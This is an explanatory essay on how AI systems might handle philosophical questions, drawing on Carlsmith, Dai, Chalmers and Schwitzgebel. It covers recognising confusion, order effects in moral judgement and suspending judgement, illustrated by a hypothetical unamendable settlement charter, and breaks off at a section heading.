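# Recognizing philosophical confusion and knowing when not to decide

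## Why an AI's philosophical judgement might matter

Philosophical questions are those with no agreed method for finding or checking the answer. Examples include whether insects suffer in a way that matters morally, and whether a world with more people in it is better for that reason alone. Philosophers who disagree about insects cannot run a test to settle the matter, as chemists can by heating a sample when they disagree about its melting point. Some philosophical disputes have gone on for more than two thousand years.

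Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions. It includes reaching correct answers and handling open questions, where the available reasons do not yet justify settling on an answer. People handle open questions, well or badly, whenever they have to act before they know what to think. AI systems may have to do the same, sometimes when making irreversible decisions.

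### How AI systems come to meet philosophical questions

Users do ask chatbots about free will, but an AI's philosophical judgement matters more when it has to interpret its instructions. Developers instruct AI systems in ordinary words such as "honest" and "harmless", which people learned from ordinary cases. Suppose an AI system must summarise ten thousand pages of records in one paragraph for a minister. It can predict, far better than any human adviser could, which conclusion she will draw from each possible selection of true facts. More information about the records will not settle whether it is dishonest to pick the selection that leads her to the conclusion the system thinks correct.

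In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes one part of philosophy as working out how a human concept applies where existing practice gives no clear guidance. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test the definition on someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. That person's belief is true and justified, but it seems too lucky to count as knowledge. The philosopher has to revise either the definition or the intuition, and continues adjusting them until theory and judgements fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

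A closely related problem in machine learning is out-of-distribution generalization, or how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Carlsmith suggests that the familiar uses of a concept are like training data, and that philosophy is how people extend the concept to new cases. AI systems will have to extend many concepts this way in a world that AI has transformed.

Carlsmith thinks an AI needs both the capability to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection well enough, and the disposition to actually do it. For example, a system could know exactly how thoughtful people would extend "honest" to the minister's paragraph and still extend it differently. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default, though perhaps later than people would like, so he treats disposition as the main problem.

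Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because he is unsure that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Such a question may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one answer correct. People may still care which extension an AI adopts, because one of them is in some sense theirs, though they may be unable to say which. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them chemistry.

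### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Carlsmith's account explains why the questions arise, and an older argument concerns what happens if the answers are wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has written about AI safety for many years. He argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. At first he could think of only three ways for things to go well, and other people later came up with two more.

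1. People settle every important philosophical problem before they build the AI, and then program the answers in.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, and program that into the AI, which then solves the problems on its own. Dai sets a high bar for "solve": people would have to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning.
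3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans who do the reasoning.
4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before space colonization. Humans then spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AIs. Dai calls this period the long reflection.
5. Developers make AIs corrigible, which means disposed to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for them (in this version, their users). Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have solved the problems.

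Dai thinks it is hard to reach the end of any of these routes without something going wrong. He cites competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination, and the ways people's own values can go astray. One reader dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach they find looks difficult, that is useful evidence that the problem is difficult. He seems right, but this evidence doesn't show how bad a partial failure would be.

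The routes also differ in what they produce. Advance solutions, a finished metaphilosophy, and learned or simulated human reasoning would all produce answers. The long reflection and corrigible AIs give people more time to find answers, which helps only if the world avoids an irreparable mistake in the meantime. Dai includes this condition in the corrigibility route, which requires that a lack of philosophical knowledge not cause disaster before the answers are found.

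### How many answers a good future needs

William_S, a commenter on Dai's post, asked how well people need to solve these problems. He suggested that modest philosophical progress might be enough for a pretty good future, one that avoids the really bad outcomes, and that only an optimal future might need full answers. Dai granted a significant chance that people would get lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to reduce existential risk. William_S eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but did not accept that efforts to reach a pretty good future are doomed without a great deal of it.

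Carlsmith argues that most philosophical errors are survivable. People constantly make them without catastrophe, about questions ranging from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest. Borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline. For example, someone who values life may find that there is no answer to whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, or that the pattern lacks most of what made life worth valuing. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognize that the worst things a rogue AI might do, such as killing everyone, are wrong. And an AI that is unsure how to handle a question can often just ask. Carlsmith thinks a philosophical mistake is existentially harmful only if it leads civilization more permanently down the wrong path.

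He does think some mistakes could do that. His main example is manipulation by AIs far more persuasive than any person. Other examples involve lock-in, a decision or state of affairs that later people cannot reverse. He mentions early choices about space colonization and about global governance after AI reaches human level.

Carlsmith and Dai are closer than they appear. Both would call a permanent philosophical mistake potentially catastrophic. They disagree about how many hard questions are tied to permanent decisions, and nobody has counted them. The dispute was still live in June 2026, when Dai discussed whether a good future needs philosophical convergence or only well-designed institutions in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a podcast episode from the research organization Forethought. Carlsmith also offers his reassurance without describing the skill it depends on, which is noticing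 that there is something to ask for help with.

A harsher objection came in response to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), in which he wondered why almost nobody else was working on the subject. One commenter argued that metaphilosophy is so broad that any problem eventually leads to it, and that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular contact with reality. The commenter thought ordinary humanist values would be good enough to avoid most of the very worst futures, but still wanted more years before powerful AI arrives, partly because the extra time would also help philosophy.

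### When extrapolation fails

An AI could work out what people would value if they reflected long and carefully, and then act on the result, so that nobody has to settle ethics first. Dai's approach, which uses learned or simulated human reasoning, is one version of this plan.

The first problem is choosing a method. Carlsmith points out that different people might refine and extrapolate their values differently, even on reflection, so "whose version of philosophy?" has no neutral answer. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay in January 2026, Dai wrote that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers seem to have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, or settle on a compromise between them, and he finds none of these options acceptable.

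The human values an AI starts from are also open to doubt. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to challenge those values. If such an argument succeeds against some value, an AI that extrapolates from that value starts with an error, and careful reasoning afterwards may only make the error more consistent.

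It would also be hard to tell whether the extrapolation had worked. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three processes: people propose ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and update a hidden state based on everything they have considered so far, which changes how they propose and evaluate later. A machine-learning system might imitate the evaluation fairly well, but there is little training data for the proposing, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep editing its output without ever signalling that it has finished. Even if the output eventually settles on the right answer, an observer cannot know whether the current output is final or confirm that an imitation of the machine would settle on the same answer.

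As a practical check, one commenter proposed building many different models of philosophical reasoning and taking only actions that are acceptable under most of them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Filtering the results by human judgement has its own risk. In the notes to another podcast episode, Forethought warned that if people select against moral conclusions that look weird to them, they could lock in something mediocre.

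In the guest post *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, putting the odds at maybe 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to find the correct answers to the most important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues partly by analogy with evolution, which did not select for philosophical truth but produced a general ability to reason, and with it some philosophical knowledge. Building superintelligence might have the same side effect. The estimate is not for any particular date, and it leaves a 40% chance that no such AI can exist. Bentham's Bulldog also predicts that AIs that merely resemble extremely sharp human philosophers would probably not agree on the hardest questions, since human philosophers are very far from agreeing on them.

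An AI may therefore have to act or give advice while the extrapolation is unfinished, in dispute, or impossible. It would do better to recognize that a question is open and behave sensibly on that basis than to follow whichever moral theory its training happened to favour, because accident is a poor reason to follow a theory. Dai makes a similar point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He fears that AIs will outdo humans in most areas but lag in philosophy, at a point when it seems too late to stop. He sees a slim chance of avoiding this outcome if the AIs realize that they are bad at philosophy and grasp the strategic implications, but he expects them to lack this insight by default too.

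### Four abilities

The fallback can be stated as four abilities. An AI would need to:

- notice when a question is philosophical, including when it involves philosophical confusion, a state in which the concepts used to pose the question are themselves defective or unclear, so that more facts alone would not answer it;
- keep moral uncertainty explicit, that is, uncertainty about which moral view is correct as distinct from uncertainty about the facts, for example by giving each view a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1);
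- preserve options, by giving weight to choices that leave later choices available and by treating lock-in as a cost;
- defer, by letting another person, group or process settle the question or approve the action.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai observes that humans sometimes notice an unfamiliar kind of input and feel confused, while machine-learning systems extrapolate from their training more or less at random. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly says that philosophical reasoning begins when someone notices nagging questions about a domain. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that the right attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. He thinks this attitude is hard to reconcile with aligning an AI, which seems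 to require a correct understanding of values. Carlsmith warns that good policy may depend on AIs assigning reasonable probabilities to different positions. The long reflection is a plan for preserving options on the largest possible scale, and both the corrigibility route and Carlsmith's advice to ask humans are forms of deference.

Grouping the four abilities together is a synthesis, and the claim that they make up a large part of philosophical competence goes further than either Carlsmith or Dai does. The capability Carlsmith describes includes extending concepts well, which means reaching answers that people would endorse as well as handling the lack of answers. Dai wants someone to solve metaphilosophy and sees caution as the practice to follow until then. Whether the four abilities are easier to train and check than correct answers is a separate question.

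### The settlement charter

Suppose the founding council of a large new settlement asks an AI system for advice on a charter that nobody can amend once it is adopted. Charter A would give very many people modest lives, worth living but with little to spare. Charter B would give fewer people much better lives. The council could instead adopt a provisional charter and review it later.

Even if the planners agreed on every forecast, including how many people each charter would support and how those people would live, the council would still have to decide which outcome is better. That is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about the value of bringing people into existence. Someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing will favour Charter A if the numbers are large enough, while someone who ranks them by average wellbeing will favour Charter B. Bentham's Bulldog lists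 the falsity of the average view among the things that philosophers today plausibly know, but rejecting that view does not settle the choice in favour of Charter A. Some other views hold that a life must be well above barely worth living before it makes the world better, and those views can also favour Charter B.

An AI that failed to notice the philosophical question might simply forecast everyone's wellbeing, add it up and recommend Charter A. Every calculation could be correct, and the council might never learn that the recommendation depended on the choice to add wellbeing rather than average it or set a threshold. The provisional charter avoids an immediate permanent mistake, but it has drawbacks. Families cannot plan around rules that may change, and early residents may gain enough power to influence the review in their favour. Some of the children born during the wait would also not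 have existed under either permanent charter.

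## What philosophical confusion is and how it is noticed

Philosophical confusion comes from defective or unclear concepts. The philosopher Joseph Camp gives an example in his book *Confusion* (2002). Fred owns an ant colony and thinks it contains one big ant, which he calls Charley. It contains two, and Fred thinks whichever one he sees is Charley. If one has just eaten and the other has not, is Charley hungry? Fred could record every meal in the colony for a year without getting any closer to an answer, because the name doesn't pick out either ant. He needs to drop the name or replace it with two.

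Facts can still expose a confusion. If both big ants came out at once, Fred would learn that his question was bad, though he wouldn't learn its answer. Chemists had a similar experience with phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Wood gets lighter when it burns, which suggests phlogiston has weight. But metals get heavier, so in metals its weight would have to be negative. AI Impacts' essay uses phlogiston as its example of a bad set of concepts. Supporters of the theory often made up explanations after seeing results and almost never predicted results in advance.

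In section 123 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that a philosophical problem has the form "I don't know my way about". This describes how confusion feels to someone who knows plenty of relevant facts but still can't tell what would count as an answer. But people can be confused without feeling lost. Fred thinks he knows his way about and would tell a visitor without hesitation whether Charley is hungry. People can also feel lost when nothing is wrong with their concepts, as students often do halfway through a correct proof.

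### What confusion is not

Several other states can leave a person without an answer, and Fred's colony can illustrate them all:

- **Ignorance.** Fred doesn't know how many ants he has. Counting them would tell him.
- **Uncertainty.** Fred thinks there is a 70% chance that the colony will survive the winter. He understands the question and has a credence instead of an answer.
- **Vagueness.** Some medium-sized ants are borderline cases of "big", and measuring them more precisely doesn't help. Fred can still use the word for most ants without trouble. Some philosophers think that "big" has a sharp boundary nobody can know, which would make vagueness a kind of ignorance.
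- **Disagreement.** Fred thinks the ants prefer sugar to seeds and his sister thinks the opposite, because they watched in different seasons. Their question is clear. Conversely, a whole family could share Fred's belief in Charley and never argue about it.
- **Indeterminacy.** Fred writes a story in which an ant hurts a leg, and he never decides which leg. There is no fact about which one it was, but "leg" is a perfectly good concept.
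- **Indecision.** Fred knows everything he needs to know about two glass cases and can't choose between them.

Uncertainty and indecision are easy to mix up. Lukas Gloor, who writes about metaethics, suggested to Wei Dai that mixing them up might be leading him to overestimate the difficulty of metaphilosophy. On Gloor's account, someone can be uncertain about a problem that has an objective solution, or indecisive between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two may feel much the same, but an uncertain person should look for more evidence and better arguments, while an indecisive person should get clear about the options and then pick one, since no investigation will show which is right.

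A member of the settlement council who felt torn between the two permanent charters could be in either state. If one view in population ethics is correct, she is uncertain, and picking the charter she likes would be a guess. If none is correct, she could study the arguments for ten more years and still have to pick. She can use Gloor's distinction to decide what to do once she knows which state she is in, but that requires knowing whether the question has a correct answer, which philosophers disagree about.

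### Surprise and the Bayesian account

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai gives examples of unfamiliar inputs that can make people feel confused. These include Torture vs Dust Specks, a thought experiment that compares torturing one person with putting dust specks in the eyes of a vast number of people, and the question of whether moral concern should extend to insects and to reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The feeling of confusion gives people a chance to stop and extend their usual rules in a principled way. Dai doesn't explain how the feeling arises.

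One reader of the essay proposed explaining confusion in terms of a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior that spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses and uses the rules of probability to update this to a posterior as evidence comes in. The reader suggested that such an agent, if its prior is wide, feels confused when new evidence makes its posterior more diffuse, as when a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row and then lands tails. The feeling would be useful because it prompts the agent to explore more before relying on what it thinks it knows.

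The example is easy to work out. Suppose the agent assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *h* heads and *t* tails, its posterior is the distribution that statisticians call Beta(*a*, *b*), with *a* = *h* + 1 and *b* = *t* + 1. The mean of this distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Its variance, which measures how spread out it is, is

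*ab* / [(*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)].

After 1,000 heads the posterior is Beta(1001, 1), with a variance of about 0.00000099. One tail turns it into Beta(1001, 2) and roughly doubles the variance, to about 0.00000198. It would take another 414 heads in a row to bring the variance back down. The agent has good reason to be surprised, because on average it expects each toss to make its posterior narrower.

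The account does well so far, though the signal is faint, since the agent's estimate of the chance of heads has only dropped from 99.9% to 99.8%. The account does worse when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose that after the thousandth head somebody swaps the coin for one with tails on both sides. The agent still assumes that it is watching a single coin with a fixed bias.

| Tosses so far | Estimated chance of heads | Standard deviation |
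|---|---|---|
| 1,000 heads | 99.9% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 1,000 heads, then 1 tail | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 heads, then 500 tails | 66.6% | 1.22 |
| 1,000 heads, then 1,000 tails | 50.0% | 1.12 |

The posterior spreads out until about the 500th tail and then starts to narrow. By the end the agent is confident that the coin is close to fair, though it has just seen a thousand tails in a row. If confusion were the spreading of the posterior, the agent would have stopped being confused about halfway through the run, while the evidence against all of its hypotheses was still growing.

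Counting the switches between heads and tails would catch the mistake, because a fair coin should switch about a thousand times in 2,000 tosses and this sequence switched once. But somebody has to think of that check. The agent could instead start with a wider prior that allows for swapped coins, which would solve this problem but not any others it hadn't thought of. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say how likely heads would be if it were true.

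A malformed question is worse, because an agent can have well-behaved credences about it. Fred might think it 60% likely that Charley is hungry, lower that figure when he sees one big ant eat, and raise it when he sees the other searching for food, while still following the rules of probability. A diffuse posterior isn't a sign of confusion. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a large jar should have very spread-out beliefs, even though nothing is wrong with the question.

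Another reader of the essay came closer to Fred's problem, suggesting that when a pattern looks complicated, people suspect they have treated two variables as one and look for a way to separate them. Fred's record of Charley's meals would look oddly irregular, and it would become simpler once he divided it between two ants. This works when a confusion produces odd-looking data, but the council's forecasts would not look odd, however carefully an AI searched them.

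### Taking the disputed word away

Other ways of finding a confusion involve examining the question itself. The best-developed one is for disputes about words. William James described people arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him from the other side. They disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in that sense he does go round it. But he is never beside or behind it, so in another sense he doesn't.

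The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a word. It can be hard to say what a word means, so he offers a test that doesn't require a definition. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, it is part of the dispute if agreeing on the new sentence, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the old one.
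3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the original dispute was verbal, unless the parties have run out of words to state it in.

When the people under the tree stop saying "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. In other disputes, a disagreement may remain after the word is dropped. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would have them call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, in which case their dispute was real. But if they agree about everything each kind of freedom involves, including how valuable it is, they were only arguing about which one to call "freedom".

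A person can also use the method alone. Someone who claims that free will is compatible with determinism can try to restate the claim without the words "free will", and an AI system could do the same with a draft answer.

Some people will still insist on asking which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that once they agree on everything else, it is hard to see what the answer could affect besides how people use the word. He accepts that word use sometimes matters a great deal, as when a court has to decide whether an act counts as murder.

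The method also helps with the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace the planks of Theseus's ship one at a time until none of the originals remain, while a collector builds a second ship from the discarded planks. Which one is the ship of Theseus? If people stop saying "the same ship", they can agree on the complete history of every plank. They may still argue about which ship Theseus's heirs own or which one a museum should buy. Property law might settle the first argument and the museum's purpose the second, without anyone having to solve the original puzzle. Most people who argue about the ship seem to be having a verbal dispute.

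A metaphysician might object that identity is too basic to describe in other words. Chalmers takes this kind of objection seriously for a few terms, such as "ought", "conscious" and "exist". In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who banned that word might be unable to state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. He calls these bedrock disputes, meaning substantive disputes that nobody can restate in more basic terms. Some philosophers might say there is no bottom layer, only a web of related words, and Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against them.

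The dispute over the settlement charter seems to reach bedrock quickly. If the planners stop saying "better", they can agree that Charter A produces more total wellbeing and Charter B a higher average, but they still disagree about which one the council ought to adopt. Without "ought" and its synonyms, they may be unable to state their disagreement, even though they would vote differently. An AI would be wrong to dismiss their dispute as semantics, at least if Chalmers is right about "ought".

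Part of the dispute may still be verbal. One planner might call a life "worth living" if the person living it is glad to be alive. Another might use the phrase only for a life good enough that its existence makes the world better. If they stopped using the phrase, some of their disagreement about Charter A could disappear, and they would see the rest more clearly.

### Asking why the question seems to arise

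Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, described a different method in a series of essays in 2008. A person stuck on a question asks what makes it seem like a question. "Why do I have free will?" becomes "Why do I think I have free will?" The new question has an answer even if the old one is nonsense, because something must have caused the belief. The person then describes, in ordinary terms of cause and effect, how a mind would come to find the original question natural, and checks whether anything about that question is still puzzling.

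People keep track of objects, including the ship, partly by what they are made of and partly by their continuous history. These nearly always go together, so one label per object is enough. The sailors and the collector separate them, so it seems that the label must go to one ship or the other. Once they see this, many people find little left to wonder about.

The method also helps explain the charter case. Total wellbeing is average wellbeing multiplied by the number of people, so when two options involve the same number of people, the one with the higher total also has the higher average. Most everyday choices are like this, or close enough, so people can learn to call one outcome "better for everyone overall" without ever choosing between total and average. The council's charters would create populations of different sizes, so that idea no longer gives a single answer. When a concept combines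 two measures that have always agreed, an AI could treat this as a warning sign and should check whether they still agree in the case it is facing.

But explaining why people find the charter question hard doesn't dissolve it, because the council still has to choose. Explaining what causes a belief also doesn't show that the belief is about nothing. A neuroscientist might one day explain exactly why people believe that seven is prime, and seven would still be prime. The method dissolves a question only when the explanation accounts for all of the puzzlement without needing the question to have an answer. People will often disagree about whether it does, and someone who feels that nothing is left to explain may just have stopped looking.

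### Changing the wording and the order

A third check is to ask the question in two wordings that everyone accepts as equivalent, or to ask two related questions in both orders, and see whether the answers change. This requires no theory about the question. If philosophical training made people good at noticing irrelevant influences on their judgement, professional philosophers should do well on this test.

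The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), comparing philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into its path. Other pairs were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl, and about acts and omissions, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one.

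People who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then give Switch a similar rating. Those who saw Switch first often approved of it but still condemned Push. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger across all the scenarios (Schwitzgebel 2011, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*).

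The order also seemed to change which principles the philosophers accepted. Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck scenarios also favored the same response, the gap grew to 70% versus 28%. For people with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, it was 62% versus 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that many philosophers judged the cases first, under influences they weren't aware of, and then chose a principle to justify the judgement.

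Perhaps the philosophers answered too quickly, or real experts would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the study in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) to give expertise the best chance of helping. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a new scenario called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trap door in front of the boxcar. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

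The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would otherwise kill 800 people. The safe programme would save 200 of them, while the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead saw the same options described by how many people would die.

| Result | Group | First condition | Second condition |
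|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Rated Push or Drop the same as Switch | Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Chose the risky programme | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
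| Chose the risky programme | Other participants | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise that made these effects smaller. The effects were just as large among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, were experts on it, or already had a stable opinion about it. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first trolley scenario, and made them more likely to rate the two scenarios differently. But order still mattered just as much. The larger shift among ethics specialists could easily be due to chance.

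The finding about principles held up less well. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The difference could be due to chance, and it runs in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that differences in the design might explain this. Until someone replicates the 2012 result, the claim that order affects philosophers' judgements of cases is much better supported than the claim that they pick principles to fit those judgements. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, states that later work has confirmed the effect of order on philosophers' judgements.

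Some of the shifts might be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the two descriptions differ. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts should know the numbers are exact, and that people who read the sentences this way should show the same pattern in both disaster scenarios. Responses to the second scenario instead moved closer to an even split. Fifteen seconds is also a very short time for philosophical reflection, and the experiments can't show what philosophers would conclude after thinking about a puzzle for a month.

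Even taken at face value, the results show that people's verdicts are unstable, not that their question is confused. People may guess that a jar holds more sweets if they hear a large number first, but the jar still contains a definite number. Stability doesn't prove much either, since Fred would say the same thing about Charley in any order. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post asked whether philosophers' verdicts would become stable if they knew about the effect. Schwitzgebel replied that they might, but possibly in a way that doesn't track the moral truth.

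The check is most useful for showing where to look more closely. An AI could describe Charter B to one fresh copy of itself as saving people from lives with little to spare, and to another as preventing most of the possible residents from ever existing. A human adviser given both descriptions would remember the first while reading the second. If the copies made different recommendations, the council should not rely on either until someone had worked out why. The wording might be hiding a disputed concept, or the model might simply be easy to influence.

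### Mistakes in both directions

An AI that misses a confusion can give precise but useless answers, as Fred would if he published a weekly estimate of Charley's appetite. It might also do harm by persuading people to act on them. The opposite mistake is to call a real question confused. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers recounts how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to dissolve the mind–body problem and the problem of the external world as verbal disputes. Chalmers shares Carnap's enthusiasm for exposing such disputes, but thinks more philosophical disagreements are real than Carnap did.

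The two mistakes have different consequences in the case of animal consciousness. Daniel Dennett argued that once people know what a creature can discriminate, report and do, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. David Chalmers thinks there is a further question, and that two people could agree about everything a mouse's brain does and still really disagree about whether the mouse has experiences. If Dennett is right, researchers who look for something beyond these abilities are wasting their time. If he is wrong and people believe him, they may overlook a fact that matters for how they treat mice.

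Dismissing a question also tends to stop people from working on it, so they are less likely to discover that they were wrong to dismiss it. Someone who takes a confused question seriously at least keeps examining it. This is a reason to demand more evidence before calling a question confused than before suspecting that it is, especially when the dismissal is convenient, as it would be for a council that already wanted to adopt Charter A. The reason is weaker when people have to act on an answer in the meantime, because a false answer to a confused question can also lead to permanent mistakes.

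Informed people often disagree about which views are confused, and each side can sound equally sure. Gloor regards concepts like "objective reasons" as permanently obscure, and thinks philosophers must choose between using them and aiming for greater clarity. Philosophers who believe in objective reasons would deny that they have given up clarity. They can reasonably ask what is wrong with the concept, besides that nobody has defined it in other terms. If Chalmers is right about bedrock, some good concepts have no such definition.

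According to AI Impacts' essay, when researchers have not converged on a set of concepts for a subject, this is a sign that none of the proposed sets is right. Its example is psychology, where many frameworks each explain some things about the mind and none explains everything. In philosophy, failure to converge is only weak evidence of this, because people also fail to converge when a question is hard, when they have different values, or when one side is right but hasn't persuaded the other.

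It helps to ask anyone who alleges confusion for a specific diagnosis. Fred's critic can say which word causes the confusion, which things it conflates, and why it seemed to work for so long. The critic can also predict where Fred's statements will go wrong, for example that he will report Charley as both fed and hungry on the same afternoon. An accusation this detailed deserves far more weight than a feeling that a view makes no sense. The two sides should also apply the method of elimination to the word "confused", because one may mean that a view contradicts itself and the other only that it relies on a concept they don't want to use.

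If they still disagree, an AI adviser can give some credence to the question being confused and some to its having an answer. It can suspend judgement between the two and still ask what each would mean for the decision. A planner who thinks population ethics is confused still has to recommend something to the council, and may favour a provisional charter for the same reason as a planner who expects to find the right theory later. If their recommendations differ, the AI should tell the council that its choice of charter depends on whether there is a real question to answer.

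## Suspending judgement and still acting

Someone who suspends judgement on a question has considered it and takes a neutral attitude to it, without believing any answer. The settlement council could suspend judgement on which charter is better and would still have to decide how many families to admit next spring. This raises the questions of what the neutral attitude is, whether anyone can act while holding it, and how to tell when someone is holding it too often.

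### What it is to leave a question open

Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that people can have no belief either way about a question without suspending judgement about it. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Nor had most of her readers suspended judgement about whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. They could understand the question and had no belief about the answer, but until she raised the question they had no attitude to it at all.

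Friedman then adds conditions to the lack of belief, and finds a counterexample each time.

| Added condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The person has considered the question | A reader starts wondering about the jury, the plumber calls, and the reader drops the question |
| The person resists believing either answer | Someone terrified of spiders refuses to form any belief about their eyesight, to avoid thinking about them |
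| The person lacks a belief because of the state of the evidence | Someone is agnostic about Martians because nobody can find out whether they exist. NASA announces a test, with no results yet. The reason has gone, but the person is still agnostic |

Friedman concludes that suspending judgement means having an attitude that expresses one's indecision. An agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists. She also notes that people who think there is no fact about whether Rick is tall are not agnostic about his height. So suspending judgement suits a question that may have an answer, and someone who becomes convinced that a question is confused should drop the question instead.

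Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, uses a lottery to argue that suspending judgement is not just having a credence of one half. In a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket holder's credence that she has won should be slightly above one half, but she should surely still suspend judgement. Counting credences close to one half as suspension doesn't solve the problem, because of an argument of Friedman's that del Rio adopts. Suppose someone has no evidence about *n* unrelated claims and has a credence of one half in each. Her credence must then be (1/2)ⁿ that all of them are true and 1 − (1/2)ⁿ that at least one is. With ten claims, these are about 0.1% and 99.9%. If she may suspend judgement on these combined claims as well as the individual ones, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can be a case of suspension.

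If every such credence *is* a case of suspension, though, belief requires certainty. Nobody who knew the odds could believe that a given ticket in a fair million-ticket raffle will lose. Del Rio thinks this consequence is unacceptable and concludes that there is no good way to define suspension by credences alone. One could instead reject a step in the argument, since a person who is 99.9% sure that at least one of ten claims is true might reasonably just believe it. For practical purposes, the raffle example is enough to show that a credence alone doesn't settle whether someone is suspending judgement. An AI may give 60% to the view that Charter A is better and still be leaving the question open. It may also print "50%" without ever having considered the question.

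### The link to inquiry

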